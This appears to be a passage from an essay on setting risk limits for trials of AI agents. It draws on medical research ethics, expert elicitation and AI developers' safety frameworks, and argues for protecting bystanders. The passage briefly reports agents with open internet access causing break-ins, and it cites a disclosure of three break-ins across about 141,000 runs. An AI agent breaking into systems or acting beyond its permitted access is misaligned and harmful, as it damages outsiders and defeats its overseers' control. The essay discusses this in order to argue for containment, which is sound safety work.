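| Road traffic in the UK | 25 | Person a year |
| Firefighting | 34 | Fire incident |
| Military service | 376 | Person a year |
| Donating an organ while alive | 300 to 5,000 | Donation |
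| Car crashes in the US | About 10,500 | Lifetime |

Road travel alone could support limits that differ by a factor of about 3,000, depending on whether the organisers count the risk of one ride or of a lifetime. The natural comparison for a 90-day trial is 90 days of road risk, which in Britain is about 6 deaths per million, so a limit of one in a million is stricter. But people travel by road to get somewhere, and organ donors know whom they are helping. A household that gains a few pounds from a battery trial has less reason to accept the same danger.

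Research ethics often uses a standard of this type called "minimal risk". *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* quotes the American definition, which requires that the expected harm or discomfort be no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Walking to a shop for food and visiting a doctor are typical examples. Committees mainly use the standard to decide when a study can have a quicker review or proceed without consent. Research can exceed minimal risk, because informed volunteers may accept more.

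The risks of daily life are a poor standard for acceptable risk in places where daily life is dangerous. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out that the standard would seem to allow enormous risks to children in a war zone. South Africa's Medical Research Council therefore refers to daily life in "a stable society". *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* argues that everyday risks are a fair standard because they reflect a reasonable trade-off between staying safe and living a meaningful life. This reasoning applies better to a trip to see friends than to a company's experiment, although a society may also reasonably want the knowledge that experiments produce.

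A good record in earlier studies cannot prove that a strict limit was met either. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 infection studies with more than 15,000 participants, in which 24 people had serious adverse events and nobody died. By the rule of three, the risk of death could still have been almost 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the limit in the battery example.

### Judging each part of a trial separately

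A trial often combines procedures that might help participants with others that only produce data. Component analysis, a method from Charles Weijer and Paul Miller, prevents researchers from using the benefits of the first kind to justify the risks of the second. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* sets out the tests for each kind. A procedure that may benefit participants must be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable given those benefits. There must also be honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better, known as clinical equipoise. If a procedure only produces knowledge, researchers must minimise its risks and show that the knowledge justifies them. When participants are vulnerable, those risks must be no more than slightly above minimal.

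In the battery trial, the agent's normal switching might lower a household's bill. Suppose the engineers also want to disconnect some homes at night to see how the agent recovers. The household gains nothing from that test, so a lower bill cannot justify the danger. The engineers could run the same test in an empty house.

*The Ottawa Statement* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) adapted the method to trials that assign whole groups, such as schools or clinics, to different conditions. For trials outside medicine, it asks whether the intervention is consistent with competent practice in the relevant field. That is difficult to judge when no practice exists. Electrical engineers can assess the switches, but no profession controls 2,000 homes second by second, so there are no practitioners who could disagree about the best way to do it.

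Miller and Brody's "non-exploitation" framework is a rival approach that doesn't need an established practice. According to *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, it requires that researchers avoid excessive risks and that participants understand they are volunteering for an experiment. But someone still has to decide which risks are excessive.

### Asking experts for missing numbers

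The weakest figure in the battery example is the 1 in 1,000 chance that a cut-off causes serious harm. If no records exist to estimate it from, the organisers can ask experts. In a structured expert elicitation, they question each expert separately, so that one confident person does not sway the rest, and ask for a range as well as a best estimate. Some methods also include test questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

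The way organisers combine the experts' estimates can change the result. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of serious harm at 1 in 100, 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000. The median, 1 in 1,000, would allow two cut-offs in the trial. The average would allow fewer than one, because the most pessimistic estimate raises it so much, to about 1 in 380. The organisers should therefore choose the method before they see the estimates.

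They can also split the question among several assessors. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies estimating the risk of a biological attack could ask separate assessors about each stage, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage has less opportunity to steer the total. For the batteries, one expert might estimate a 1 in 50 chance that a home has someone who depends on electrical equipment, another a 1 in 10 chance that the equipment's backup fails, and a third a 1 in 2 chance that help comes too late. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000.

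But if each of the three estimates is half the true value, the result is one-eighth of the true risk. Multiplying also assumes that the stages are unrelated. Someone who lives alone may be less likely to maintain the backup and less likely to get help, which would make the true risk higher than the result.

### Thresholds at AI companies

Developers of the most capable AI systems have a similar problem, because nobody has a record of the harm a more capable system might do. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that these developers did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon.

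A model's capabilities are easier to test than its risk, but the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society could respond. A risk limit might state how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a successful attack. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set such a limit, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and then base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds.

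At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but under the agreement they could define these by capability. Progress towards numerical limits since then seems small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework zero both for stating its risk tolerance in numbers and for consulting the public or regulators about it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' criteria for accepting risk are still mostly capability thresholds.

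Ziosi and colleagues also note that developers use different baselines. A company might compare its model with a world without AI, or with one in which competitors' models are already available. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take competitors' expected releases into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If ten companies each added one percentage point to the chance of an attack, each would add little by its own measure, but the total chance would rise by about ten points.

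### Agents with open internet access

Several steps of the procedure fail when developers test an agent with open internet access. The organisers can list some harms, including break-ins, harmful software, leaked data and unauthorised spending, but they cannot usefully bound the worst outcome because the agent can try to reach almost any connected computer. They cannot set a limit for each person at risk either, because they do not know who those people are.

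When no reference practice exists, those setting a limit could still cap the number of harmful events, for example at one break-in per 100,000 runs. Showing that an agent meets this limit would take 300,000 runs without a break-in. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins from a review of 141,006 runs. If each happened in a single run, the rate was about 2 per 100,000, or about twice the hypothetical limit.

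Asking the model what it would do is not a substitute for those runs. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answers to short, invented scenarios are a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do. A questionnaire usually states the important facts and offers a few possible answers. A working agent may have to infer the facts from hundreds of emails and files, and it can act in many more ways. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, but a failure rate based on such answers would be very weak support for a trial.

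The organisers should therefore limit what the agent can reach. They could give it a stored copy of the web, or allow connections only to sites whose owners have agreed to the test. Network equipment outside the agent's control should enforce the restriction. These measures make the test less realistic, but a developer who gives the agent unrestricted access cannot show that the test stays within any serious limit on harm to outsiders.

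### Whether a guessed number is better than none

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a numerical risk limit even when the evidence is poor. A company that sets its limit before it estimates the risk cannot easily decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also helps the company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. And a limit on risk lets engineers look for cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes one safeguard may soon be out of date.

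Koessler and colleagues take the objections to risk limits seriously. AI risks are hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from and people still understand poorly why AI systems fail. A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the calculation can make a convenient guess look like a measurement. Copying a limit from another industry doesn't remove the guesswork, since they cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries. They conclude that risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

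In medical research, regulators worldwide usually set no fixed risk limit for infection studies, according to Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues, although one set of international guidelines holds that some risks are unjustifiable however valuable the research. One proposal they describe requires the expected benefit to the population to grow much faster than the risk to participants. A study with a 10 percent risk of death would need a benefit 100,000 times the expected harm. This approach is flexible, but it requires estimating two uncertain numbers instead of one, and the benefits of an experiment are often harder to predict than its dangers.

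A guess is most useful when the organisers can make a sound decision even if it isn't exactly right. In the battery trial, the five experts' estimates would permit anywhere from 0.2 to 20 cut-offs. At every figure in that range, it makes sense to exclude homes with medical equipment and limit how many homes one fault can affect. The guess would not be good enough to justify skipping those safeguards on the chance that the most optimistic expert is right.

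### Who should choose the limit

The company that runs a trial knows most about the agent but gains from a loose limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limit, but encourage companies to experiment with limits in the meantime. A regulator would need enough expertise to check the company's estimates and perhaps to make its own.

Specialists and the public may also disagree about the right level of risk. In a British survey that Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues cite, experts on infection studies were more willing than the public, at every level of risk, to let volunteers take part. The public may have understood less about the safeguards, or the experts may have been too attached to their own methods. One way to use both views is to collect them, screen them for prejudice and look for positions that also fit widely held ethical principles.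 Whoever screens the views has a great deal of influence, so they should publish which views they set aside and why.

Organisations cannot accept risks on behalf of everyone in them. Weijer and colleagues allow a head teacher, for example, to give permission for a school to join a trial, but this does not replace the participants' consent. Similarly, a landlord could allow the electricity company to install equipment in a block of flats, but could not consent for the tenants.

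Steel (2026) argues in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that researchers do not usually need a community's separate permission, because in a democracy the community has already set its conditions through the law, and researchers who obey the law have met them. This argument is stronger for medical trials, which have detailed rules, than for trials of office or web agents, which have hardly any. Legislators who have never considered such trials have not really given the public's permission for them. Steel accepts that consulting a community can add value, especially where its political institutions work badly.

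### What bystanders are owed

Organisers first have to work out who is a participant and who is a bystander. Weijer and colleagues count anyone whose surroundings the researchers deliberately alter as a participant. By that definition, everyone who lives in a home with a test battery is a participant and must consent, while a neighbour or an overnight guest is a bystander. A guest may bring a breathing machine into a home that the company thought had no medical equipment.

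SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from a committee that advises the US health secretary, found that many ethics boards consider bystanders even though American research rules, like the device rule, mostly leave them out. It recommended that boards identify and reduce risks to bystanders, particularly those who do not know about the danger and cannot protect themselves. To keep the work manageable, boards would review only risks that are greater than minimal.

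A stricter standard came from an ethics panel that considered deliberately infecting volunteers with the Zika virus, which can cause severe birth defects. As Steel reports, the panel held that risks to people who cannot know about them, avoid them or consent to them are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to "near-zero". Researchers can sometimes do this through the study's design. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes isolating infected volunteers until they are no longer contagious, which protects outsiders but burdens the volunteers. Keeping an agent off the open internet is also meant to protect outsiders, and it burdens only the researchers.

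Steel argues that requiring consent from every bystander would make nearly all research impossible, although it would protect bystanders most. A trial that brings more traffic to a street affects everyone on it, and any one of them could stop the trial by refusing. He adds that people also impose small risks on each other without consent in ordinary life. Someone who drives puts pedestrians at a small risk, and someone who stays at home very slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrians and the neighbour could veto these risks, the same person could not drive anywhere or stay at home.

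Steel successfully argues against a universal veto, but does not show that bystanders should face more risk than participants who have not consented. Weijer and colleagues would let a committee waive participants' consent only if the trial is not feasible otherwise and the risk is minimal. It would be strange to allow a greater risk to people who may not know about the trial. Minimal risk is therefore a sensible upper limit for bystanders in trials of AI agents, and organisers should go below it where they can easily do so.

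Bystanders should also get information when it would help them. SACHRP lets boards decide that this is impractical or would harm a participant, for example by revealing an illness, but neither problem arises with the batteries. The company could write to the neighbours before the trial and give them a phone number for someone who can restore the power. It should also promise to pay for any damage without requiring the neighbours to prove that the agent was at fault.
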